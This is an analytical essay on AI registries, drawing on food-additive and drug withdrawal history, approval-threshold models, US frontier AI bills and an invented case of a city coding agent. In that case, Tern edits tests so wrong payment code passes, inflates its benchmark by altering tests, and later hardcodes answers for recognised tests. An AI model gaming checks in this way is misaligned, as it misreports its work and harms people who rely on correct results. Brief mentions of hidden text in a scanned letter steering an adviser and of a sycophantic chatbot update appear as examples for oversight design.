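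For a registry, the risk that staff will work around a withdrawal is probably more important than the lost output. If caseworkers lose an approved summariser, some may paste tenants' letters into a public chatbot on their own phones. The office would then have no logs or control over the data, and wouldn't know which model had produced a summary. A dangerous system should still be shut down, but the office should have a fallback ready. For a week or two, that could be extra staff and a simple checklist.

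### What a withdrawal notice should contain

Suppose the registry withdraws the housing office's adviser because text hidden in a scanned letter can change its recommendation. Besides the reason and the test that a repaired version must pass, the notice should cover the following:

| Part of the notice | What it could say about the adviser |
|---|---|
| What is withdrawn | The registry code, the hashes of all affected versions, their aliases, and any models fine-tuned from them |
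| What must stop | Any automatic use of scanned letters to recommend ending a subsidy, whichever model or script does it |
| When it ends | No recommendations from today. Staff may use it to search typed case notes for another 60 days. |
| Dependent systems | The appeals office's letter generator, which reads the adviser's output, stops today as well |
| Exceptions | None. Any later exception will name a responsible manager and an end date. |
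| Past decisions | Caseworkers will recheck every subsidy ended on its advice, starting with tenants who face eviction |
| Records and copies | Keep all logs and one sealed copy for investigators. Delete the rest and search for their hashes. |
| What to use instead | The online form and manual review. Public chatbots are not an approved substitute. |

The office should also write to the affected tenants in plain language and tell them how to challenge a decision. Tenants whose rent payments have stopped will not understand a registry code, and many will not know that software was involved.

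An office would most like to leave out the row on past decisions, because it creates evidence for claims against the office. Frimpong expects few organisations to volunteer this information. He suggests that regulators or large buyers require it, and that staff who report faults in good faith have some protection, as they do in aviation. A city could write this requirement into its purchasing contracts and its own rules before approving a system, while nobody has a mistake to hide.

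## How fast a registry can learn and act

Four delays can keep a harmful product in use long after its approval. Someone has to notice a sign of trouble (detection), experts have to work out what it means (assessment), an authority has to act on their finding (decision), and people have to stop using the product (phase-out). A registry needs to know which delay is longest, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Better monitoring, for example, would not have removed the American food dye Red No. 3 any sooner, since its regulator had the evidence for almost 35 years before acting.

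### Where the food cases lost time

| Case | Warning | Assessment | Decision | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown FK | 1987: UN agencies' experts withdraw its intake limit | 2010 | 2011 | June 2013, although nobody was using it by then |
| Red 2G | By 2007: new evidence about aniline | 5 July 2007 | 26 July 2007 | The following weeks, as sausages reached their use-by dates |
| Titanium dioxide | September 2016: EFSA asks for more tests | May 2021 | January 2022 | August 2022, plus the shelf life of existing stock |
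| Avoparcin | May 1995: Denmark bans it | May 1996 | January 1997 | 1997, although resistant bacteria remained for years |
| Red No. 3 (US) | 1980s: studies find cancer in rats | 1990 | January 2025 | January 2027 in food, January 2028 in medicines |

The warning dates are approximate, because a historian could usually find an earlier paper that raised the same worry. The time between assessment and decision is easier to measure. In the European cases it ranged from three weeks for Red 2G to about a year for Brown FK.

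Red No. 3 is a cherry-red dye that the EU still permits, as erythrosine (E 127), in a few cherry products. The US first listed it in 1907 and permanently listed it for food and swallowed medicines in 1969, according to the order that ended its American approval (Federal Register, 2025). In 1990 the FDA refused to make the dye's provisional approval for cosmetics permanent because it had caused cancer in rats, according to FDA's *FD&C Red No. 3*. The Delaney Clause, a provision of US law, treats any colour additive that causes cancer in people or animals as unsafe, however small the risk.

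The same reasoning applied to food, but the food listing was a separate regulation and stayed in force, so companies could still use the dye in food after they could no longer use it in lipstick. The FDA said in 1990 that it would "take steps" on food, according to *FDA moves to eliminate carcinogenic Red 3 from foods* by CSPI, a consumer group. In 1992 it announced plans to revoke the permanent listings (Devine News' *FDA revoked authorization for Red Dye No. 3 this year*), but it didn't follow through, citing the resources this would take. It acted only after CSPI and 23 others petitioned it in 2022.

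The delay may have harmed few people or none, since the FDA attributes the cancers to a hormonal mechanism specific to rats. But that was not why the agency kept the dye, because the Delaney Clause did not let it weigh the size of the risk. The law required the agency to delist the dye but did not make anyone start the procedure. An AI registry could make the same mistake if it sets strict grounds for withdrawal but no deadline for its staff to apply them.

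Companies sometimes stop using a product long before the authority acts. In August 2026 the FDA was taking comments on revoking approval for Citrus Red No. 2. Beach (2026), in *Deadline looms for comments on regulation regarding food dye*, expects the revocation to have virtually no effect, because the industry gave up the dye several years ago. A delisting date is therefore a poor guide to how long people were exposed. For a hosted AI model, a registry could instead use the date of the last logged request.

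### How long harmful medicines stayed on sale

Medicines provide many more cases. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' databases, reference books and journals for medicines that companies or authorities had withdrawn in any country. For each medicine, they looked up when it was launched, when a report of the harm was first published and when it was first withdrawn.

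| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The medians do not add up because each may come from a different medicine. For the middle half of the medicines, the interval between report and withdrawal ranged from one to 15 years.

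Reports came sooner for newer medicines, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to better monitoring. But part of this trend is automatic, because a medicine launched in 2005 could enter a study of withdrawals up to 2013 only if its problems emerged within eight years. Earlier reports did not lead to faster action. A likely reason is that the evidence in 71% of cases consisted of case reports, which are doctors' accounts of particular patients. A report that a patient's liver failed after they took a drug does not show that the drug caused the failure.

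News of a danger did not always reach other countries, either. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 lost their approval in just one country. The study cannot show how fast regulators should act, because it leaves out false alarms and medicines that stayed on sale with a new warning.

Canada's experience suggests that more reports alone may not help much. According to *How safe are new drugs*, annual reports of adverse reactions in Canada rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions rose by 107%. Yet the share of new drugs that eventually left the market stayed about the same across four five-year periods. The study suggests that monitoring may have improved while review before approval became less strict. Many of the extra reports may also have been about side effects doctors already knew about. An AI registry with millions of log entries could have the same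 problem if nobody had time to read them.

### What deadlines do to approvals

An obvious remedy for delay is a deadline. Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. A law passed that year let it collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review targets, which later settled at six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals then piled up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those last weeks later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts than other drugs. The researchers suspect that reviewers had to rush the final stage, when they settle the label and the plan for managing risks. An agency is criticised at once for missing a deadline, but a bad approval may take years to come to light.

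FDA officials had disputed an earlier version of this research. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 data after correcting what they considered clear errors and adding other possible explanations. They found the link neither robust nor statistically significant.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined informal deadlines for drug approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, and its results are consistent with the original finding. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, more than double the average for other months, and there were smaller surges at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more serious adverse effects, even after adjusting for the disease, the year and other characteristics. US application dates showed no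 sign that companies had timed their submissions to produce the December surge.

Cohen and colleagues think that regulators like to finish pending drug reviews before the new year. They roughly estimate that the resulting haste causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. Whatever the right speed is, reviewers have no good reason to be less careful at the end of the year than at other times.

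A registry that promises an answer in 30 days should therefore let its staff stop the clock when evidence is missing. EFSA often does this with new additives. In July 2026, its *Update on the evaluation of new food additive applications* (2026) marked seven of 13 applications as needing more data. Cohen and colleagues also suggest a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during a surge get another review before final clearance. An AI registry could likewise review components approved in a busy week a second time, and limit their use until then.

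### When to approve and when to withdraw

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how much evidence a regulator should wait for. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The regulator starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Before approval, the evidence comes from tests, which cost money but don't expose the public to harm. After approval, it comes free from ordinary use, but a bad product harms the public for as long as it stays on the market.

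Henry and colleagues state the belief as the probability that the product is good. Put the other way round, as the probability of harm, their solution works like this:

1. The regulator approves a product once the probability of harm falls below an approval threshold.
2. Until then it continues testing, unless the probability rises so high that further tests are not worth their cost.
3. After approval, it withdraws the product if the probability rises above a withdrawal threshold, which is higher than the approval threshold.

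Between those two thresholds, the regulator would neither approve a new product nor withdraw an existing one. A new product can wait while tests continue. Withdrawing an existing one, which is permanent in the model, would end the evidence from its use and lose its benefits if it turned out to be good.

The size of the possible harm also matters. If a bad product does as much damage as a good one does good, expected harm exceeds expected benefit once the probability that the product is bad passes 50%. If the damage is nine times as large, the threshold falls to 10%. The regulator waits until slightly past the threshold, since further use might show that the product is good.

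This gives authorities a defensible reason to leave an additive on sale during a re-evaluation. But the argument holds only if they learn something from its use, and they learn almost nothing from people eating a dye, because nobody records who ate it and cancer has many other causes. A registry has more reason to wait when an AI component has good logs. But it can usually reinstate a component after further tests, so it loses less by withdrawing early than the regulator in the model does.

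Suppose the registry for the city housing office approves components with less than a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault and withdraws them above 50%. It estimates that a new adviser has a 5% chance of such a fault, or odds of 1 to 19, and approves it. Caseworkers then send in reports that are each three times as likely if the fault is real, so each report triples the odds of a fault.

| Reports | Odds that the fault is real | Probability |
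|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |

After one report, the registry would keep the adviser in service but would no longer approve it if it were new. After three reports, the registry would withdraw the adviser. Withdrawal would take three years at one report a year, or three weeks at one report a week.

The calculation assumes the reports are independent, so three complaints about the same letter should count for little more than one. It also leaves out the periods without reports, which are mild evidence of safety. If caseworkers would send one report a week about even a sound system, three in three weeks would be no cause for alarm. The registry therefore needs to know how many complaints its other components receive.

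### How liability moves the thresholds

So far the regulator has made both decisions. In the model, a firm left to itself would launch at once and never withdraw, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Many AI suppliers are in a similar position, since customers pay for each request whether or not the answer is right.

Henry and colleagues model liability as a charge the firm pays for as long as a bad product is on the market. If the firm's profits include the whole benefit of a good product, charging it for the full harm leads it to choose the same thresholds as the regulator. When other people share the benefit, as they do with a vaccine, the full charge is too high, and the firm gives up on testing too early, launches too late and withdraws too soon.

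A lower charge can correct the withdrawal threshold. But the firm then has less at stake than society, whether the product is good or bad, so it spends too little on tests and launches too early. In the model, the best policy therefore depends on how much other people gain from a good product. If they gain little, the regulator should set both thresholds at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage excessive testing. If they gain a lot, it should drop liability and make both thresholds more lenient, so that firms don't give up on useful products.

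The housing office could put a charge of this kind in its contract, so that the supplier pays for each week a confirmed fault remains. The charge suits mistakes that recur, but it would not make the supplier withdraw a system that had just leaked every tenant's file, because the harm would already be done. The registry would have to order that withdrawal itself.

Penalties can also discourage suppliers from looking for faults. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that can investigate a product only after launch and a firm that can look for harms earlier by diverting resources from development. The fines and bans that lead the regulator to make efficient decisions leave the firm with no reason to look, because anything it found would earn it nothing or bring a fine. The model mainly concerns products that are hard to modify, such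 as asbestos, and developers can often repair software, but the warning about incentives still applies. The housing office should charge its supplier for leaving a fault in place, not for reporting one.

A regulator can also promise not to reopen an approval. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study when it should do so for activities that are hard to undo and whose effects become clear only after they begin. Merged companies are hard to separate, but a hosted model is usually much easier to switch off, so an AI registry has little reason to make such a promise.

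### How long an AI model stays available

A registry's timetable also has to fit how long the product stays available. The table shows how long developers offered, or plan to offer, four models released in 2025 to customers who build software on them.

| Model | Release | Shutdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 4½ months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | Almost 13 months |
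| GPT-5 mini | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |

Successors appear much sooner than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 after 97 days and GPT-5.2 after another 29. By 26 June 2026 it had reached GPT-5.6, six numbered steps in 323 days, or about one every eight weeks. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 after 75 days and released Opus 4.5 after another 111.

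If a developer sells a model for twelve months and the registry takes nine months to review it, the same time EFSA has to review an additive, departments could use the model for only the last three months. If the developer gave 60 days' notice before retiring the model, the notice would arrive about a month after the approval. A 30-day review would leave eleven months of use. A nine-month review of the GPT-4.5 preview would have ended months after the model was shut down.

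The shorter review finds fewer problems, but the registry can make up for some of that with evidence from use. If an adviser makes a serious mistake in one file out of 1,000, an office needs to process about 3,000 files to have a 95% chance of recording at least one such mistake. At 20,000 files a year, the housing office would take just under eight weeks to do that. Forty offices of the same size that pooled their logs would take less than a day and a half. Someone would still have to recognise the mistake, which is harder than recording it.

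An organisation that runs its own registry, such as the housing office, has an advantage over government regulators because it can look at its own files. Dave and colleagues point out that regulators cannot observe how well a model serves its customers, so they rely on public test scores, incident reports and news coverage.

Frequent updates also make the odds harder to calculate. Suppose two reports have raised the probability of a fault to 32% when the supplier releases a new version. If the registry resets the probability to 5%, a supplier that updates every two months could avoid withdrawal indefinitely, as long as reports arrived slowly. But if the registry keeps it at 32%, it ignores the possibility that the update fixed the fault. If the registry thinks there is an even chance of that, it should start the new version at 16%, plus an allowance for new faults. That is above the maximum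 for approval, so the new version should pass a test for the suspected fault before departments switch to it.

### How fast developers undo a bad update

Hosted AI systems are much easier to phase out than food, because the developer can replace a faulty version for everyone at once. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it even praised users' harmful ideas. OpenAI reported that the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

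In July 2025, a faulty update led xAI's chatbot Grok to post antisemitic messages. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the company. Users noticed the problem quickly because it was visible in Grok's answers.

Less obvious faults can last much longer. On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which made some of the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the correction, including to its cloud partners, on 18 September, 44 days after the fault began. Anthropic said that its tests had missed the drop in quality, that other bugs had made the problem harder to diagnose, and that privacy rules had limited what engineers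 could see of users' conversations.

The developers chose which incidents to describe, so these examples leave out faults that nobody noticed or disclosed. They also concern software that the developer runs, whereas the tool postmark-mcp, described earlier, was installed on users' machines. Researchers exposed its email-copying update after about a week, but removing the package from its public catalogue did not affect the copies users already had.

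For AI-enabled medical devices, Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall, which is longer than in these incidents but shorter than the ten years for newer medicines. A chatbot's user can see flattery on the screen, but a hospital may not learn that software missed a tumour until the patient comes back ill.

### Harms that take years to appear

Some harms from AI would develop as slowly as a cancer. A caseworker who has relied on the adviser for five years may no longer be able to judge a difficult file without it. A slight bias against one group of tenants may be invisible in any single decision and show up only as higher rates of debt and eviction. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the authority used its algorithm for about six years. Logs provide limited help with such harms because they record what the system recommended, not what happened to the family afterwards.

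A longer review before approval would not solve this. If a harm takes five years to appear, a nine-month review will miss it just as a 30-day one will, and departments will lose eight more months of use. Toxicologists can look for effects that might take decades in people by studying rats, which live only two or three years. Nobody has a comparable way to detect early that caseworkers will lose their skills.

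The registry therefore has to look for slow harms while the system is in use. The housing office could choose 5% of its files at random, have caseworkers decide them without the adviser, and compare those tenants' outcomes over several years with the other tenants' outcomes. At 20,000 files a year, that would be 1,000, enough to reveal a large difference in evictions but probably not a small one. The office could also test each year whether caseworkers can still find errors unaided.

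By the end of a five-year comparison, the office might have used five different models. The registry should record the results under the category of use, here advising on rent subsidies, as well as under each model's code. Otherwise each new model would start with a clean record, even if the harm came from how the office used them all.

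## Proposed AI registries, a worked entry and the objections

Proposals for AI registries differ on whether the body that keeps the list should also judge what goes on it. Some would only require developers to report what they have built, while others would make them wait for permission.

### Registers, certificates and licences

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each national government keep a database of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. A developer would register a model before releasing it, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would give the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the sources of its training data, its security measures and the results of the developer's own tests.

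The proposal rules out licensing and mandatory standards, so officials could not use the registry to refuse a model with alarming test results. But businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered, and developers who failed to register one would pay a share of their turnover in fines. The registry would resemble a positive list that included every model with complete paperwork.

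REACH, the EU's chemicals law and one of the precedents McKernon and colleagues cite, goes further. It requires companies to register every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and to get special authorisation for those of high concern. A government could likewise register most AI models and require authorisation for a few.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certifying deployments instead of models. Assessors would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. In high-risk settings, a deployment would have to reach the minimum score on all five, so a high score for records could not offset a low score for human control. Assessment would lead to approval, approval with conditions, or denial. The certificate would state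 the permitted scope, any conditions, the expiry date and whether the authority had revoked it. It would also include a hash of the evidence file so that later changes to the evidence could be detected.

The certificate is a better idea than the scores. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet a deployment passes if its score is at or above the threshold, which makes sense only if a higher score means lower risk. The third-party score would have to combine discrimination, job losses and geopolitical effects in one number. A registry could issue the same certificate based on ordinary pass-or-fail tests.

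In the United States, support for licensing has fallen and then recovered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. The federal government later turned against regulation, and a consensus began to form around published safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they manage risks. By December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier models before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. None has become law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

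| Bill | Who assesses | What a developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Private organisations with a government licence | No approval. In the July text, a published report on the model |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | A model that meets government standards. The Commerce Secretary can block it |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval |

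The MONITOR Act is therefore the only one of the three that would create a true positive list. The SAFE AI Act comes close, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although its emergency powers would apply almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger rules. The other two bills would also leave stronger state laws in place. This is a change from September, when Senate negotiators had a draft that would override those laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

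The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, shows in detail how such a law might work. It provides for a public list of large developers rather than their models. To build or run a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a statement naming its main owners and contacts, and renew it every year.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could limit the order to particular users or uses. The order would have to describe the danger and state the criteria for lifting it. Anthropic received no detailed account of either when the government forced it to withdraw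 two models in June 2026. A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days and a final one after up to 90, though the Secretary could renew it, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Officials could raise that figure but not lower it. Barring them from lowering it is a mistake, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so dangerous models could fall outside the law.

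### An illustrative entry for a coding agent

None of the bills is meant for the software an ordinary public office uses, which can do serious damage without killing 50 people. The following entry illustrates how a city could list such a system itself. The agent, the city and all the figures are invented.

The city's IT office maintains the program that calculates rent subsidies and wants to use Tern, a coding agent that reads bug reports and proposes repairs. Tern runs an open-weight model on the city's own servers, so the registry's staff can hash the model's files. The registry approves this configuration on 1 February 2027.

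| Field | Entry | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code | CA-0417, which the registry will never reuse | The confusion caused by reused Codex numbers |
| Parts | Tern 3.1, with hashes of the model, its instructions and each tool's code and description | Batch marks on food additives |
| Tools | Read bug reports and source code, edit a copy of the code, run its tests | Registration of tools by version in the MCP registry |
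| Permissions | No internet and no tenants' records. A programmer must approve each change. | Least privilege, from computer security |
| Permitted use | Repairing bugs in the city's internal software | Permitted foods on the Union list |
| Maximum level | 40 proposed changes a week, as many as the programmers can read carefully | Maximum levels on the Union list |
| Evidence | Repaired 431 of 600 past bugs, with no serious fault found in the repairs. Hash of the evidence file attached. | Certificates proposed by Saparning |
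| Expiry | 31 January 2028 | Approvals of feed additives and encryption modules |
| Triggers for review | A new model version or tool, a serious incident, a new method of attack | Extra assessments in the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, and EFSA's early re-evaluations |
| Incident reports | To the registry within 72 hours | The same bill's deadline for developers |

The evidence supports a cautious approval. There were no serious faults in 431 repairs, so the city can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.7%. At 40 changes a week, or 2,080 a year, that could still mean about 14 serious faults a year, so the safety case also depends on the programmer's check.

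Anyone can look up the entry and its current status. The registry uses six labels: recorded (submitted but not yet assessed), approved, narrowed, suspended, historical (the approval has expired and only existing uses may continue) and withdrawn. It doesn't use Saparning's "approved with conditions" because every entry has conditions. The public version omits server names and gives the reason, as the FRONTIER Act would require of a developer that redacted a report.

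In May the supplier releases Tern 3.2. The original approval included a change control plan of the kind the FDA accepts for medical devices. Under the plan, a new version may replace the old one if it repairs at least as many of the 600 test bugs. A bug counts as repaired if the software's own tests pass afterwards. Tern 3.2 repairs 468, so the registry's staff add it to the entry.

In early September a programmer asks Tern to fix the part of the subsidy program that counts income from a second job. Tern gets the calculation wrong, then edits the test so that the wrong answer passes. The programmer sees that all the tests pass and approves the change. Thirty-seven households receive too little money, and one of them calls the housing office.

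Investigators then look again at the May results. Tern 3.2 had altered the test in 29 of its 468 apparent repairs, and the plan had wrongly counted these as repairs. It had repaired 439 bugs, hardly more than the old version.

| Date | Status | What the public record says |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Approved | Tern 3.1 may repair bugs in internal software if a programmer approves each change. Expires 31 January 2028. |
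| 14 May | Approved | Tern 3.2 has passed the planned tests and replaces 3.1 by 14 June. The expiry date stays the same. |
| 9 September | Approved, incident reported | A change that Tern proposed has caused 37 underpayments. The city is correcting them and investigating. |
| 10 September | Suspended | Nobody may use Tern before 25 October unless the registry ends the suspension early. To regain approval, Tern must be unable to edit tests, and programmers must recheck all its earlier changes. |
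| 18 October | Narrowed | Tern may repair screen layouts and help pages. It may not edit tests or any code that calculates payments. |
| 20 January 2028 | Withdrawn | Tern failed a new test for cheating, and the supplier has offered no repair. Programmers will recheck its changes since October by 31 March. The code and all earlier records remain here. |

The 45-day limit on the suspension comes from the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders. To avoid the regulators' early mistake with konjac jellies, the registry bars every coding agent on its list, not only Tern, from editing the tests used to evaluate its work.

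The final withdrawal resembles that of titanium dioxide, because a better evaluation overturned an earlier approval. Once Tern could no longer edit tests, it wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer in nine of 200 tasks. The other coding agents on the list undergo the same evaluation.

### False assurance and the cost to small firms

The label "approved" may have contributed to the underpayments. A programmer who knows that experts have examined Tern has less reason to read its work closely. Saparning objects to audits and compliance certificates on similar grounds, since an organisation can follow all the right procedures and still deploy a biased or unsafe system. The certificate he proposes has the same weakness, because a valid signature proves what the assessors decided, but they may have been wrong.

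A longer warning on the entry would probably not help much, since people soon stop reading warnings. The city could do better by planting a known fault in one of every 50 proposed changes, about 42 a year, to check whether its programmers remain alert. If the programmers began to miss these faults, the registry could reduce the weekly maximum. Abolishing the list would not remove the problem either, because staff would then trust a famous brand or a salesman instead.

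Approval also costs money, which large companies can afford more easily, so lawmakers often exempt small firms. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER text would require independent assessments only of developers that had, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. This would spare start-ups, but because a developer must meet both thresholds, it would also exempt a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on models for its own use and sold almost nothing, even though its models could be as dangerous as anyone's.

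A city could more simply pay for the tests itself and run the same ones on every product. Suppliers would still have to answer questions and provide documents, but they would not have to pay for a study before knowing whether they had a customer.

### Who controls the list

Critics of approval regimes worry that companies will write the rules and that politicians will use the rules against companies they dislike, and there is evidence for both worries.

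In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Shortly before, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations had written to the Senate (ARI, 2026) asking that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards.

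Independent assessors are one remedy, but how well they work depends largely on who hires them. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose its own licensed assessor. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, said in a statement quoted by Capitol Releases that he wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The text would let the government revoke an assessor's licence if the models it had verified turned out to be poorly controlled. But it would also protect assessors from lawsuits, except those over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. An assessor would therefore have a reason to please its client every six months, when its reports fall due, but would risk its licence only if something went badly wrong. Having a regulator assign assessors to developers would remove much of this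 conflict of interest.

Political misuse is at least as serious a risk, given that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over a contract term. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult the under secretary responsible for AI security before issuing an emergency order, but could ignore the advice. Requirements for written facts, an end date and published conditions make abuse easier to expose in court, but a determined Secretary could still stop a model for several weeks on a pretext.

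Separating assessors from decision-makers, as food law does, would offer some further protection. An AI registry could publish the assessors' opinion even when the decision goes against it. It should also let outsiders rerun its tests unless this would reveal a method of attack. The city's IT office should not run the registry that approves its own tools.

### Too many systems and too few reviewers

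*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) raises the staffing objection that a gate before release "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's AI testing body. If it had too few staff, it would have to delay models or approve them without adequate review.

The problem may be manageable at the national level, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. The FRONTIER Act relies on such an industry, and the duty it creates to hire an assessor would begin only a year after the government licensed the first assessor with spare capacity. If no suitable assessor came forward, the duty would never begin.

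A registry of deployments would have many more entries. Reviewing the 400 configurations used by the city's forty departments, at three working days each, would take 1,200 days, or about a year's work for six people. If 300 of them only summarise or search documents, departments could run a standard test on those themselves and file the results, and the registry could check a random sample. The other 100 would take 300 days, which two reviewers could manage in a year. Some departments would describe a risky system as a simple one to avoid the queue, so the registry should check what each sampled system actually does.

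If the registry still fell behind, it could require a department to give up an old system before submitting a new one. That would be unpopular, but departments that had to choose would probably find some tools they no longer need.

### Harms that no entry covers

The last objection is that a registry lists individual components, but whole systems cause the harm. Tern's underpayments happened only because an agent could edit tests, a programmer trusted the tests, and a payment program acted on the result. An assessor who examined only the model might have found nothing wrong.

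Listing configurations answers part of this objection, and it also lets the registry forbid dangerous combinations of tools that are harmless on their own. But a configuration covers only one organisation's systems. Suppose a large landlord uses an agent to dispute the city's subsidy decisions, and the city uses another to answer. Each agent could behave acceptably in its own tests, yet together they could send thousands of letters about one family. Neither registry entry would cover the exchange. Such problems already occur, as the ARI letter mentions a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" in the summer of 2026.

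The registry cannot test its registered systems in advance against every other system they might interact with, but it can at least file each incident under every code involved, so that investigators notice when the same pair of codes keeps appearing.

A frontier model can also do harm inside the company that develops it, before anyone outside has a product to list. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having assessors examine the developer as a whole, including its internal use of models, its monitoring and its response to earlier findings. An assessor who decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have to report this within seven days. For such risks, supervising the company is likely to work better than listing its products.

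### Liability and disclosure instead of approval

If approval has so many problems, a government could instead let developers release what they like, make them publish what they know, and allow injured people to sue. The draft statute *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combines transparency with the common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case. It also sets a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary state rules.

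This approach has advantages. Officials do not have to predict which uses will go wrong. The developer, who knows most about the model, has a reason to find faults before its customers do. Useful products reach people without waiting for approval. Courts judge harm that has already happened, after hearing evidence from both sides.

American states have so far made more progress on disclosure than on liability. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills shifted towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

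Lawsuits work best when a harm is large enough to sue over, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for. The city's tenants would lose too little to justify suing. If each of the 37 households lost €80, the total would be €2,960, less than a lawyer would charge to find out what Tern had done. After a catastrophe, a bankrupt developer could not compensate thousands of victims. Liability also needs a clear standard of care. In its comments on a blueprint for regulating frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology describes liability as the hardest part to specify, and notes that the blueprint states it only as a single principle.

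Disclosure helps only those who can act on it. A tenant who read that Tern sometimes cheats on tests could not choose a different coding agent, but the city could. Published test results and incident reports are therefore most useful to an organisation that keeps a list, because the organisation can demand an explanation or stop buying the system.

Approval and liability can also work together. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act combines government testing with liability for unintended actions that harm third parties. A city could approve an agent and still make the supplier pay for confirmed faults. A tool that drafts posters for the city's swimming pools would need only disclosure and an ordinary contract, because staff can see a bad poster and throw it away.

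### A buyer's list or a general law

Most of these objections are stronger when the list binds more people. If a city refuses an agent, the supplier can still sell it to somebody else, but if a national authority refuses it, nobody in the country may use it, so a mistake or favouritism does far more harm.

A buyer can also read its own logs, interview its programmers and change an entry the same day. It needs only authority over its own purchasing, not a new law. According to PolicyRisk, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked some state rules for developers but still left states free to set conditions for what they buy.

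But a buyer's list protects only the people that buyer serves, so it cannot stop a model from helping a stranger attack the city's water supply. Small towns may also be unable to run a list on their own, but a sector, such as hospitals or local government, could share one. The sector's body could test each model and tool once, and each member would decide on its own configurations, since Tern might be safe in an office with careful programmers and unsafe in one without them.

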